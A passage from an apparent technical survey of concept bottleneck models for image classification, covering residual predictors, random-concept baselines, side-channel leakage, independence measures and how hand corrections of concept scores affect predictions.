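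| CUB (200 bird species) | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 | 92% |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 | 94% |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 | 76% |

The CIFAR and CUB figures are accuracies, and the COCO-Stuff figures are mean average precision. The skin lesion figures are AUROC, the probability that a random malignant image gets a higher score than a random benign one, so guessing gives 0.5.

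Yuksekgonul and colleagues write that the hybrid matches the original in every case, but on CIFAR-100 it is two points short. The figure of 76% for ISIC is very uncertain, because the hybrid's result has a standard error of 0.056 and the whole gap is only 0.085. For HAM10000 there was hardly any gap to close, because eight concepts were almost enough. However, the network had been trained on that task, and its embedding may vary so strongly with the diagnosis that many other sets of eight directions would have done nearly as well.

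A better concept bank also narrows the gap. On CIFAR-100, replacing 170 concepts learned from labelled images with 527 taken from CLIP's text encoder raised the concept-only accuracy from 0.520 to 0.600. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) introduced PCBM-ReD, a post-hoc bottleneck whose test accuracy is on average only 0.41% below that of a linear classifier on the full embedding, though it is higher on several datasets. This leaves little accuracy for a residual predictor to restore. Specialised fields such as skin tumours remain difficult, because the general-purpose models that describe the concepts may lack the right terms.

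### When the residual predictor changes the answer

If the residual predictor changed the prediction only where the concepts failed, the concept weights would still explain most predictions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues checked this by comparing the predictions of the PCBM and the PCBM-h on the same images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The two nearly always agreed when the PCBM was confident and differed mostly when its confidence was low and its answer was probably wrong. The researchers report that these changes helped fix mistakes. The residual predictor also changed the PCBM's confidence less when that confidence was high. They conclude that the residual predictor intervenes only when necessary.

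On CIFAR-100, the residual predictor was needed quite often. Accuracy rose from 52% to 68%, so it must have corrected the concept-only answer for at least 16% of the images. Those images make up nearly a quarter of the ones the hybrid classified correctly (16 out of 68).

The pattern with confidence is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a residual predictor that contributed the same amount on every image would produce it too. Suppose there are two classes and the residual always adds 1 to the difference between their scores. If the concepts give a difference of 0, the probability of the first class goes from 0.50 to 0.73. If they give a difference of 4, it goes only from 0.982 to 0.993, because it was already close to 1. Similarly, a fixed addition changes the predicted class only when the concepts' own margin is small. Testing whether the residual predictor contributes less on confident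 images would require comparing the scores it adds, which neither agreement nor confidence measures.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that the residual component may dominate when the bottleneck is insufficient, and suggest that future work should limit it explicitly. They add that the concepts' net effect may change once the residual is present, even though the concept weights stay the same.

### Why the concept bank hardly matters

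Every step from the embedding to the hybrid's class scores is linear. Let S be the matrix that turns an embedding into concept scores, W the concept weights and R the residual weights. Leaving out constants, the class scores are

W S a + R a = (W S + R) a.

If V is the weight matrix of any linear classifier on the embedding, choosing R = V − W S makes the hybrid identical to that classifier. This works for every S and W, whether the concept vectors are accurate, mislabelled, random or all zero. The constants can be matched in the same way.

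The loss depends only on the sum of the two parts, so without a penalty on R, the best hybrid has the same training loss as the best ordinary linear classifier on the embedding. For four of the six datasets (both versions of CIFAR, COCO-Stuff and ISIC), the "original model" in the table is a linear classifier that Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained on the embedding. The hybrid recovers the original's accuracy because it can become the same kind of model.

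In practice the concept bank has a little influence, because the penalty favours small residual weights and training may stop before the optimum. On CIFAR-100, the better bank, which uses CLIP concepts, raised concept-only accuracy by 8 points but hybrid accuracy by only about 1 point, from 0.680 to 0.691. On CIFAR-10 the gains were 5.6 and 0.3 points. Hybrid accuracy therefore gives almost no information about the quality of the concepts, so concept-only accuracy should always appear next to it.

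The same algebra means that the division of labour between the two parts is arbitrary unless something fixes it. Take the example from the first section, with an embedding of (3, 1), weights of (1, −4) and one concept along the first axis. All of the following give the same output of −1:

| Concept weight | Residual weights | Concept's contribution | Residual's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, −4) | +3 | −4 |
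| 5 | (−4, −4) | +15 | −16 |
| −2 | (3, −4) | −6 | +5 |

They also agree on every other input, so no amount of data on the hybrid's predictions could show which split is right. PCBM-h selects one by the order of training. It fits the concept predictor first, to explain as much as possible, and then fits the residual predictor to what is left. A practical advantage of this order is that the concept part works on its own. But fitting the concept predictor first also credits it with anything that correlates with its concepts.

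If the second coordinate is usually close to a third of the first, a concept weight fitted before the residual predictor comes out near −1/3, as with the new head in the first section. To restore the weights (1, −4), the residual predictor must then have the weights (4/3, −4). The weight of −1/3 correctly describes the concept path, but the residual predictor also uses the first coordinate, and its weight of 4/3 brings the total to 1.

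The method of Sani and colleagues avoids this problem if its assumptions hold. It estimates the weights of the readable variables using only the variation in those variables that the summary of the other variables cannot predict. In PCBM-h, the concept scores are computed from the embedding, so the embedding predicts them exactly and there would be no variation left for estimating the weights.

A related design feeds the concept scores and the activation into one layer, so no training order determines how the prediction is split between them. In the version that *Concept Cones* describes, the concept scores also pass through a nonlinear function, so the algebra above doesn't apply exactly. But with all the concept weights set to zero, the layer is still an unrestricted linear classifier on the activation, so accuracy is just as poor a guide to the concepts.

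### Random concepts

Even for a plain bottleneck, which has no residual predictor, high accuracy is not good evidence that the concepts are meaningful. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept vectors with random ones. They drew each number from a normal distribution, scaled the vectors to length 1, froze them, and trained only the final classifier. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CUB and a synthetic dataset, accuracy rose with the number of random vectors and approached that of the network without a bottleneck. Bottlenecks with real concepts did only marginally better than random ones of the same size. Midavaine and colleagues had already reported high accuracy from random concepts in their 2024 replication of PCBM.

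A small calculation shows how this can happen. Take the embedding (3, 1) again and two arbitrary vectors, (1, 2) and (3, 1), and use plain dot products as scores. The scores are 5 and 10. Two equations in two unknowns are enough to recover the embedding, so a classifier can compute the original output, a₁ − 4a₂, from the scores alone. It works out as

−2.6 × (first score) + 1.2 × (second score) = −13 + 12 = −1.

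If somebody had named the first vector "striped" and the second "furry", the output would be exactly right, but the explanation that stripes count strongly against the class and fur counts for it would be meaningless.

Schmalwasser and colleagues prove the general case. Suppose the embeddings, which have d numbers each, all lie in a flat subspace of m dimensions. Then a = Uz, where the columns of U are m perpendicular directions and z holds the m coordinates. A random matrix P with K rows turns the embedding into K scores, PUz. If K is at least m, the columns of PU are linearly independent with probability 1, and its pseudoinverse, written (PU)⁺, undoes the multiplication:

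z = (PU)⁺ × scores, and so a = U(PU)⁺ × scores.

Applying the original head to this a gives the original prediction on every image. When the head is linear, the whole calculation is a single linear layer, the kind of classifier a concept bottleneck normally uses.

The number of concepts needed depends on m, which can be much smaller than d. Real embeddings probably lie near a curved surface rather than in a flat subspace. For that case, Schmalwasser and colleagues use a known theorem about random projections, under which the number of random vectors needed to preserve distances grows linearly with the surface's dimension but only logarithmically with d. Recovering the embedding may then require a nonlinear classifier.

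A plain bottleneck's accuracy is therefore evidence for its concepts only to the extent that it exceeds the accuracy obtained with the same number of random vectors. The comparison is informative when there are very few concepts, because random vectors then lose a lot of information. In a hybrid, even a handful of random concepts would be enough for high accuracy, because the residual predictor can supply the missing information.

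### What goes wrong with the concept scores

Schmalwasser and colleagues then tested whether the concept layer is faithful, by which they mean that its scores match the concepts present in the image. This is a different requirement from reporting what the model depends on. They used Elements, a synthetic dataset of objects with known shapes, colours and textures. Besides the usual trained classifier, they ran an oracle classifier that applies the true rule from concepts to classes, so it can only succeed if each score measures the concept it is named after. With 36 classes, guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.03.

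| Source of the concepts | Concept accuracy | Trained classifier | Oracle classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images from the task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Images of a very different kind | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Labels from CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Labels from DINOv3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Labels from Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

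The trained classifier's accuracy is nearly perfect in every row, so it shows none of the differences. On most real datasets, this accuracy would be the only number available, because nobody knows the true concepts.

The second row illustrates one source of bad scores, a shift in the concept data. If the vector for "striped" comes from pictures of abstract patterns, it may separate those patterns well (the concept accuracy on them was 0.98) and still misclassify striped objects in the task. Schmalwasser and colleagues bound the concept error on the task images by the error on the concept images, plus half a measure of the difference between the two sets, plus terms that they take to be constant or negligible. To estimate the difference, one trains a classifier to predict from an image's embedding which set the image belongs to. If the classifier's error rate is e, the estimate is 2(1 − 2e),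 which runs from 0, when the classifier does no better than chance, to 2, when it makes no mistakes. On Elements, this estimate had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual loss of concept accuracy. It requires no concept labels for the task images, so anyone who builds a PCBM from borrowed images could compute it.

The other source is systematic error in labels from a vision-language model. Random errors do little harm, as the third row shows, because they cancel out during training. If a model labels an image "boat" whenever it contains water, the errors do not cancel, and the concept vector ends up detecting water. For the kind of concept layer that Schmalwasser and colleagues analyse, label errors do not shift the optimum if they are uncorrelated with every coordinate of the embedding.

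The paper proposes this correlation for ranking imperfect labelling models, but it ranks them badly on the paper's own data. It favours Grounding DINO, whose average correlation was 0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. Yet Grounding DINO's oracle accuracy of 0.04 is the worst in the table and barely better than guessing. Concept accuracy is misleading here too. Grounding DINO is an object detector trained on natural photographs, and it rarely recognised the concepts in these drawings of geometric shapes. Any one object lacks most of the shapes, colours and textures, so a concept layer that keeps predicting "absent" is usually right but useless for telling the classes apart. Of these measures, only the oracle classifier shows the failure clearly, and it requires a known rule from concepts to classes.

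### Changing a concept by hand

The main practical appeal of a concept bottleneck is that a person can correct it. In a hybrid, a correction changes the class score by the same amount as in a plain bottleneck, but it may no longer change the decision.

Suppose a skin-lesion classifier outputs "malignant" when its total score is positive. The concept "blue-whitish veil" has a weight of 1.5. For one image, the model gives the veil a score of −1, and the concept part as a whole contributes −1. A dermatologist sees a veil and changes the veil's score to +1, which adds 1.5 × 2 = 3 to the concept part.

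| Residual's contribution | Before | After | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain bottleneck) | −1 | +2 | changes to malignant |
| −4 | −5 | −2 | stays benign |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | +2.5 | changes to malignant |
| +2 | +1 | +4 | was already malignant |

The dermatologist's correction changes the answer only if the residual's contribution lies between −2 and +1. When the residual contributes −4, the correction raises the probability of malignancy from 0.7% to 12%, whereas in the plain bottleneck it raises it from 27% to 88%. The list of concepts doesn't explain why the answer stayed the same. The −4 might come partly from the network's original failure to detect the veil, because the residual predictor still uses the uncorrected embedding.

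Permanent changes to the concept weights also help the hybrid less than the plain bottleneck. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained models on biased images, for example tables that always appeared with a dog, and tested them on tables with a cat. They then set the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero and scaled up the remaining positive weights. Over ten such cases, this raised the plain bottleneck's average accuracy from 0.656 to 0.750 and the hybrid's from 0.657 to 0.713. The researchers suggest that the residual part still carries information about the dog.

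The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The hybrid gained less than the plain bottleneck in six of the ten cases, but it gained more in three. In a second experiment with CLIP concepts, 30 volunteers chose which of a class's ten most important concepts to delete, without seeing how the accuracy changed. The gains were almost equal, 0.099 for the plain bottleneck and 0.094 for the hybrid. The residual probably interferes more when it has picked up more of the unwanted information, and that amount can vary between models.

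In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024) corrected the concept scores of individual images, replacing more and more of them with the true values, and plotted how well the model then predicted the label. A steep curve means corrections help a lot. Adding a linear residual predictor to a post-hoc bottleneck improved the predictions slightly but did not significantly change the steepness of the curves.

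This fits the arithmetic above, since each correction moves the score by the same amount with or without the residual. The residual pushes some images out of the range in which a correction changes the answer, but it can bring others into it, and the two effects may roughly balance across a dataset. That balance doesn't help the dermatologist with the image at −4. The result is also weak evidence about cases where corrections work well, because Laguna and colleagues deliberately ran this comparison on datasets where the plain post-hoc bottleneck had responded poorly, so there was little steepness for the residual to reduce.

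On synthetic data with an incomplete set of concepts, corrections made the post-hoc bottleneck's predictions worse. Laguna and colleagues think this may be due to leakage, where the concept scores carry information about the label beyond the concept itself. A classifier that has learned to use this information loses it when somebody overwrites a score with the true value. Adding a residual predictor did not help, even though the extra information could have reached the output through it. In PCBM-h the concept predictor is frozen before the residual predictor is trained, so it keeps whatever reliance on leaked information it has learned. On two sets of chest X-rays, where the concepts were radiologists' findings, corrections helped slightly at best and sometimes did harm, with or without the residual.

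Laguna and colleagues' own method changes the activation itself. They train a probe to predict the concepts from the activation, then search for a nearby activation for which the probe gives the corrected concepts. The rest of the network runs on this new activation, so no second path carries the old information. On chest X-rays, corrections did not help the unmodified network, and Laguna and colleagues suggest that it may not have relied much on those concepts. Corrections did help after they retrained the layers above the edited activation so that corrections would reduce the error. On MIMIC-CXR, their main X-ray dataset, the retrained network also predicted slightly better before any correction, with an AUROC of 0.808, against 0.789 for the original network and 0.801 for the plain post-hoc bottleneck.

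## Side channels trained together with the concepts

PCBM-h trains its concept part first and freezes it, so the bottleneck still works without the residual predictor. The models in this section usually learn both parts at once. One encoder turns the image into concept scores c and a further list of numbers z, and one predictor computes the answer from c and z. The path through z is a side channel. Many papers call z the residual, although it is not defined by subtraction. Training fills z with whatever makes the predictions more accurate.

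The usual training objective rewards accurate concept scores and accurate labels but doesn't require the labels to depend on the scores, so the side channel can re-encode the concepts. Suppose a single concept determines the label, its score c is +1 or −1, and the side channel z contains a copy of c. The predictor can output 0.3c + 0.7z, but any other positive weights that add up to 1 fit the data equally well. If the encoder misses the concept in an image, both c and z are −1. A user who corrects c to +1 changes the output from −1 to 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the label stays wrong.

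The side channel can also compute the label itself, so that the predictor's output no longer depends on the concept scores. The scores may still be accurate, because a separate term in the objective trains them.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes a hybrid bird-recognition model with 22 concept units and 500 side-channel units. Correcting its concepts by hand did not improve its accuracy. On average, the hybrid and a model without a side channel shared only 2.01 of their five most heavily weighted units for each species, while two models without side channels, trained from different random starting points, shared 4.45.

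### Switching the side channel off

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how much a model relies on its side channel by running it in two modes:

default mode: p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) · p(z | x) · p(y | c, z)

bottleneck mode: p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) · p(z) · p(y | c, z)

x is the image, y is the label, and the sums run over all values of c and z. The modes differ only in the middle term. In bottleneck mode, z no longer depends on the image, so two images can get different answers only if their concepts differ. For a side channel made of ordinary numbers, the simplest way to remove this dependence is to replace z with its average over the training images.

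The sidechannel independence score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which the model gives the same prediction with the side channel on and off. A score of 1 means switching the side channel off never changes the prediction.

PCBM-h fits this scheme too, with the residual's class scores as z. Its CIFAR-100 accuracy is 0.680 with the residual and 0.520 without it, so removing the residual changes at least 16% of the predictions, and the SIS is at most 0.84. The SIS could be as low as 0.20, because both versions must be right on at least 20% of the images but could disagree on all the others. Finding the actual value requires comparing their predictions image by image.

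A measured SIS also has a sampling error. Debot and Marra use Hoeffding's inequality, which says that for n independent test inputs

P(|measured SIS − true SIS| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n), which is about 0.043 for 1,000 inputs. If the measured score is 60%, the 95% interval runs from 55.7% to 64.3%. The paper's example gives 58% to 62% for the same case, but a margin of 2 points would need about 4,600 inputs.

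A high SIS can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. If only 5% of images have some attribute, a bottleneck mode that always answers "no" agrees with a perfect default mode 95% of the time. The score needs a baseline, such as the agreement reached by always giving the most common answer.

The same comparison can serve as a training penalty. Debot and Marra add a term to the objective that grows with the difference between the two modes' predicted probabilities. The user can adjust the term's weight to choose how much accuracy to give up for independence from the side channel. With the penalty, the model also learns the fixed value of z that it uses in bottleneck mode.

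### Interpretable representations and interpretable functions

A model can be impossible to understand even if its predictor is simple. Debot and Marra call a model functionally interpretable if people can follow the step from c and z to the answer, as they can with a linear layer, a few logic rules or a small decision tree. They call a prediction representation-interpretable if it depends only on quantities people can interpret, which in these models are the concepts.

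Neither property implies the other. If z is a single number that already encodes the label, and a linear layer passes it on, the function is clear but people can't tell what the number is based on. If z is constant and a deep network computes the label from the concepts, the prediction depends only on concepts, but people can't follow the computation. SIS measures the second property, representation interpretability.

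The two can conflict even when the concepts contain everything the task requires. Take two concepts that are each 0 or 1, and let the answer be "yes" when exactly one of them is 1. This is the exclusive-or function, XOR. A linear layer gives each case a score that is a sum of one term per concept plus a constant, so

score(1, 0) + score(0, 1) = score(0, 0) + score(1, 1).

The scores on the left would both have to be positive and those on the right both negative, which is impossible, so the best linear layer gets only three of the four cases right. A side channel solves the problem by supplying two new numbers, one for "the first concept without the second" and one for "the second without the first". The linear layer then outputs "yes" if either is 1.

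That side channel contains no information beyond the concepts. The model uses it because the predictor is too simple. If the four cases are equally common, the model's bottleneck mode can agree with the correct default mode on at most 75% of inputs. A model with a neural network as its predictor could work without the side channel, but then people could no longer read the function.

Debot and Marra tested this on MNIST-Addition, where the input is two images of handwritten digits, the concepts are the digits' values, and the task is to predict their sum. The concepts are sufficient for this task, but models trained only for accuracy still had low SIS, including those with neural predictors, which didn't need a side channel. With the penalty, the models with neural predictors reached high accuracy without relying on the side channel. Models with linear predictors were either accurate and completely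 dependent on the side channel, or independent of it and very inaccurate.

The linear models fail here for the same reason as in the XOR example, because they make a separate yes-or-no prediction for each possible sum. For a sum of 9, the prediction must be "yes" for the pairs (0, 9) and (9, 0) and "no" for (0, 0) and (9, 9). A linear layer could add two digits a and b perfectly if it instead picked the highest-scoring sum. For example, it could give each sum s the score 2s(a + b) − s², which is highest at s = a + b. Whether a model needs a side channel can therefore depend on a detail as minor as how the answer is read from its outputs.

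One of the tested designs, Concept Memory Reasoner, uses its side channel to pick one of its learned logic rules. In bottleneck mode it can apply all the rules together, which should be enough for addition, but the original version failed to learn suitable rules. When Debot and Marra supplied rules from a decision tree, the model reached near-perfect accuracy without depending on the side channel.

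The other dataset, CelebA, has about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. The tasks are to predict the labels "male", "young" and "attractive", for which the concepts, such as blond hair or a beard, are insufficient. Here too, models trained only for accuracy had low SIS, and the penalty raised it. For a model with a linear predictor, the penalty lowered accuracy only slightly, from 84.94% to 84.75%. Many of the largest weights for "young" belonged to unnamed side-channel units in the unpenalised model, whereas large weights in the penalised model belonged to concepts such as grey hair.

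The weights are weaker evidence than SIS, because the scale of a side-channel unit is arbitrary. Making a unit's values ten times larger and its weight ten times smaller leaves the prediction unchanged. The SIS comparison is also slightly uneven, because the penalised models had learned to work with a fixed z, while the others received an average z that may never have appeared in their training and that they may handle badly. This could explain some of the gap in SIS.

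### Completeness, overlap and reliance

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez proposed an earlier measure in 2022. As Debot and Marra describe it, their completeness score is the information the concepts carry about the label, divided by the information the concepts and the image together carry about it. To estimate the score, one trains a network to predict z from the concepts and checks how well the model performs with the predicted z. The score is high whenever the side channel's useful contents can be predicted from the concepts, no matter how heavily the predictor relies on that channel.

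Another approach is to keep concept information out of the side channel. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of doing so in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*. Two of them remove correlations between c and z, one by transforming both during training and the other by adding a penalty. But correlation only captures linear relationships. For example, if c takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and z is c², their correlation is zero, although c completely determines z. The third method therefore minimises an estimate of the mutual information between c and z, which is zero only if they are independent.

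They also proposed tests that replace the concepts or the side channel with values that don't belong to the image. For CIFAR-100, they used the 20 superclasses as concepts. Each superclass contains five classes, so the superclass alone gives 20% accuracy. Two different models could both be perfect on unaltered inputs. In one, z gives only the position of the class within its superclass, from 1 to 5. In the other, z gives the class itself and the predictor ignores the superclass.

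| Change to the model's input | z gives the position | z gives the class |
|---|---|---|
| Superclass taken from a random image | 5% | 100% |
| z taken from a random image | 20% | 1% |

The tests clearly distinguish the two models and show why removing overlap doesn't reduce reliance on the side channel. In the model where z gives the position, z is independent of the concepts, so there is no overlap, yet accuracy falls from 100% to 20% when z is wrong. Independence limits what the side channel may contain, but not how much the predictor uses it. If a predictor ignores z, any overlap is harmless.

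The following calculations compare the measures on small examples in which all cases are equally common and the default mode is always right. Shared information is the mutual information between c and z.

| Model | Completeness | Shared information | SIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| One concept is the label, z copies it, predictor uses only z | 1 | 1 bit | 0.50 |
| The same, but predictor uses only c | 1 | 1 bit | 1.00 |
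| CIFAR-100 with z as the position | 0.65 | 0 bits | 0.20 |
| XOR with a linear predictor | 1 | 1.5 bits | at most 0.75 |

The first two rows have the same completeness and overlap, although one model depends entirely on its side channel and the other doesn't depend on it at all. The third row has the least overlap and the lowest SIS.

Removing overlap can still make corrections work better, because the side channel no longer holds a copy of the old concept value that can counteract them. In *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, models with a plain side channel responded substantially less to corrections than versions with decorrelation or reduced mutual information. *Disentangled Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to five datasets, including CelebA, CIFAR-100 and CUB. Zabounidis and colleagues report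 significant overlap in standard models, and that minimising mutual information makes predictions depend on the concepts again and corrections more robust, without a loss of accuracy.

Debot and Marra object that removing overlap can greatly reduce accuracy when the model needs its side channel for expressive power. In the XOR example, both of the side channel's numbers are functions of the concepts, so a side channel independent of the concepts could not contain them, and accuracy would fall to 75%. This does not contradict the results of Zabounidis and colleagues if their predictors could already combine the concepts as the tasks required.

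### Dropping the side channel at random

Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) use a simpler remedy in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*. During training, their model CREAM sets the whole side channel to zero with some probability, so the predictor has to learn to work without it. Designers can also specify which concepts may influence which classes.

To check the result, Kalampalikis and colleagues compute concept channel importance (CCI), the concepts' share of the credit for the model's performance. Each of the two channels gets credit equal to its Shapley value, an idea from game theory. Here, that is the average of what the channel adds on its own and what it adds when the other channel is already there. They ask for a CCI above 0.5.

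A model can meet that threshold while relying heavily on the side channel. In the CIFAR-100 model where z gives the position, the superclass provides 4.32 bits about the class and the position provides 2.32 bits, regardless of which is counted first. If credit is measured in bits, CCI is 4.32 / 6.64, or 0.65. The model passes, although its SIS is 0.20 and holding the side channel constant would change 80% of its predictions.

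They compared CREAM with and without a side channel on four image tasks. FashionMNIST contains small pictures of clothing in ten classes, and the researchers made an incomplete and a complete set of concepts for it. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Task | Unrestricted network | Classifier on true concepts | CREAM without side channel | CREAM with side channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, incomplete | 92.68 | 60.00 | 57.10 | 92.43 |
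| FashionMNIST, complete | 92.68 | 100.00 | 92.31 | 92.38 |
| CUB | 74.91 | 100.00 | 71.13 | 72.90 |
| CelebA (smiling) | 78.47 | 84.51 | 80.69 | 80.92 |

The side channel adds 35 points of accuracy when the set of concepts is incomplete, and almost none when it is complete. The incomplete set includes the concept "tops", which fits T-shirts, pullovers and shirts equally well. The side-channel units for "T-shirt" and "shirt" varied a lot from image to image, while those for "trouser" and "dress", which the concepts identify fully, were nearly constant. This is good evidence that the side channel supplied information the concepts lacked.

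But it also limits what dropout can achieve. Kalampalikis and colleagues found that CREAM matched the unrestricted network on incomplete data even when dropout removed the side channel almost all the time. Dropout trains the predictor to work without the side channel but doesn't penalize using it when it is present. If CREAM is right at most 60% of the time without the side channel, like the classifier on true concepts, then switching the side channel off must change at least 32% of the predictions. Debot and Marra saw the same limit on CelebA, where dropout raised SIS only as far as it could without lowering accuracy. Preventing the label's training signal for the side channel from reaching the concept part raised SIS only slightly.

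Dropout did make corrections more effective. On the complete version of FashionMNIST, models with higher dropout had higher CCI, and their accuracy rose more steeply as the researchers corrected concepts.

An ordinary concept bottleneck, with no separate side channel, reached 91.19% accuracy on the incomplete version, 31 points more than the true concepts allow. Its concept scores must have acted as a side channel themselves by carrying extra information about the classes. Its accuracy fell towards 60% as the researchers replaced the scores with true values.

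### The defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga, who counts side channels as leakage too, argues that most researchers are wrong to want to get rid of this kind of leakage. Concept sets for real tasks are usually incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can list every relevant property in advance, so an accurate model has to use information that the concepts lack. On this view, the important question is whether a person can still correct the model through its concepts.

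The paper calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Sufficiency requires the extra representation to contain everything the image reveals about the label beyond the concepts. Localisation requires the information that a concept adds about the label to be in the part of the representation that a correction changes. Espinosa Zarlenga encourages both by adding an intervention loss, the model's prediction error after every concept is set to its true value. One hypothesis is that when the true concepts are available, the simplest solution for the network is to rely on them and use the side channel only for the remaining information. This fits an experiment in which a network trained with the intervention loss and no concept loss still learned units that tracked the concepts, with an average AUROC of 0.81.

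The intervention loss made the accuracy of the bird hybrid with 500 side-channel units rise as concepts were corrected. Before any correction, the hybrid's accuracy was 73.31%, compared with 47.61% for a bottleneck without a side channel, and the two predicted concepts about equally well (AUROCs of 0.937 and 0.939). Of the hybrid's top five units per species, an average of 4.31 were also in the bottleneck's top five, up from 2.01 without the intervention loss. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that it is unclear under which definition of interpretability the hybrid is worse, and therefore that claims of leakage harming interpretability are mostly unfalsifiable.

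Representation interpretability is one such definition, and SIS makes it measurable. If the hybrid with its side channel switched off did no better than the bottleneck, switching the channel off would change at least 26% of the hybrid's predictions. The overlap between the top five units can't rule out a change this large, because hundreds of small weights in the side channel may add up to more than five large ones. Debot and Marra also note that corrections can work well in a model whose side channel carries a lot of information about the task.

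Espinosa Zarlenga replies to the general worry by saying that when the concept set is incomplete, even a model without leakage can only partly explain its predictions. Such concepts can only partly explain the labels, since they don't determine them. But a strict bottleneck's prediction, right or wrong, depends only on its concept scores. The choice is therefore between a fuller explanation of a worse prediction and a partial explanation of a better one. The second may well be preferable for someone who mainly wants to correct the model.

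### Letting corrections reach the side channel

When someone corrects a concept in a hybrid, z usually stays as it was. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (October 2026) describes a design, Res-SCBM, in which z changes too. For each image, the model predicts a joint normal distribution over the concept scores and the side-channel values, including how they vary together. After a correction, it updates everything else by the standard formula for conditional distributions. For one concept and one side-channel value, this is

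new mean of z = old mean of z + (covariance / variance of c) × (corrected c − old mean of c).

Suppose the concept score has mean −1 and variance 1, and its covariance with z is 0.6. Correcting the score to 2 then raises the mean of z by 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. If the covariance is zero, the mean of z doesn't change.

The researchers tested Res-SCBM on CUB with 22 of its 112 concepts and on AwA2, a dataset of 50 kinds of animal, with 9 of its 85 concepts. These are the accuracies in per cent before any correction, with 20 side-channel values:

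| Model | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted network | 64.77 | 92.50 |
| Same design without a side channel | 49.03 | 68.43 |
| Res-SCBM without the intervention loss | 64.43 | 91.87 |
| Res-SCBM | 68.20 | 91.77 |

After correction of all the concepts, Res-SCBM's accuracy on the incomplete version of CUB rose above 90%.

Updating z may not explain much of this success. With 500 side-channel values and no intervention loss, accuracy hardly changed as the researchers corrected more concepts, although the model could still pass corrections on to z. With the intervention loss, the large model responded strongly to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga's 500-unit hybrid, which has the same loss but does not update z, also responded strongly. The loss therefore seems to matter more than the updating. The researchers also warn that the covariance for a single image may be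 small, even when concepts and side-channel values vary together across images. Corrections would then barely change z.

### One correction at a time

The intervention loss trains a model for the case where someone corrects every concept, but a doctor or birdwatcher will usually correct only a few. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) shows that partial corrections can make predictions worse.

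Suppose a model answers "yes" if it detects either of two concepts. In some image only the second is present, but the model detects only the first, so its two mistakes cancel and the answer is right. If a user corrects only the first concept, both are marked absent and the answer becomes wrong. Correcting the second as well makes it right again, so a loss computed only on the fully corrected state would not penalize the wrong answer in between.

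A side channel can cause a similar failure. Suppose a model predicts the severity of a disease as 3c + z, where c is 1 if the concept detector reports a certain finding and 0 if it doesn't, and z is the side channel's output. If the detector always misses the finding in dark images, the side channel may learn during training to add the 3 for those images. If a doctor then corrects c from 0 to 1, the model counts the finding twice.

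Verghese and colleagues prove that harm of this kind can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. Espinosa Zarlenga had already said that these two conditions alone can't guarantee useful corrections, because the outcome also depends on the predictor, so the proof weakens the defence of leakage less than it may appear to.

Their experiments cast more doubt on the remedy. They trained hybrids on CUB with 80 different sets of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With the intervention loss, correcting all the concepts helped slightly on average, but 91.2% of the orders passed through at least one state where the average prediction loss was higher than before any correction. Adding a loss that penalises any single correction that makes the prediction worse reduced this share to 51.4%. Accuracy before correction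 stayed at about 78% throughout.

The 91.2% figure overstates the problem, because each order passes through dozens of partly corrected states and a single tiny increase in the loss is enough to count. The worst increase averaged 0.0054 with the intervention loss and 0.0004 with the added loss, compared with 0.0198 for correcting everything in a hybrid trained with neither loss. These are averages over many images, though, so they could hide a few images on which a correction does serious damage. Harm was also more common when the concept sets left more of the task unexplained, which is when people add a side channel.

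## Naming parts of the remainder: ELUDE and Res-CBM

The side channels in the previous section stay unnamed, even in models where correcting the concepts works well. Other researchers keep the remainder small, look at what it responds to and try to name its parts.

### A class as a sum of concepts

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, decompose the weights of a class instead of the activation of an image. If the head is linear, each class has a weight vector w, and its score is w·a plus a constant. Their method, IBD, writes

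w = s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + … + sₙqₙ + r,

where each q is the direction of a labelled concept, each s is a positive number and r is the remainder. Multiplying both sides by the activation a splits the class score into one contribution per concept plus r·a.

The directions come from 660 objects and object parts that people had outlined in photographs. For "hedge", for example, Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from the activation at one image location whether that location shows a hedge. IBD builds the sum for each class one concept at a time, always adding the concept that shortens r the most. For a photograph that the network classified as a topiary garden, "hedge" contributed 21% of the score, "palm" 8%, "tail" 7% and the remainder 46%.

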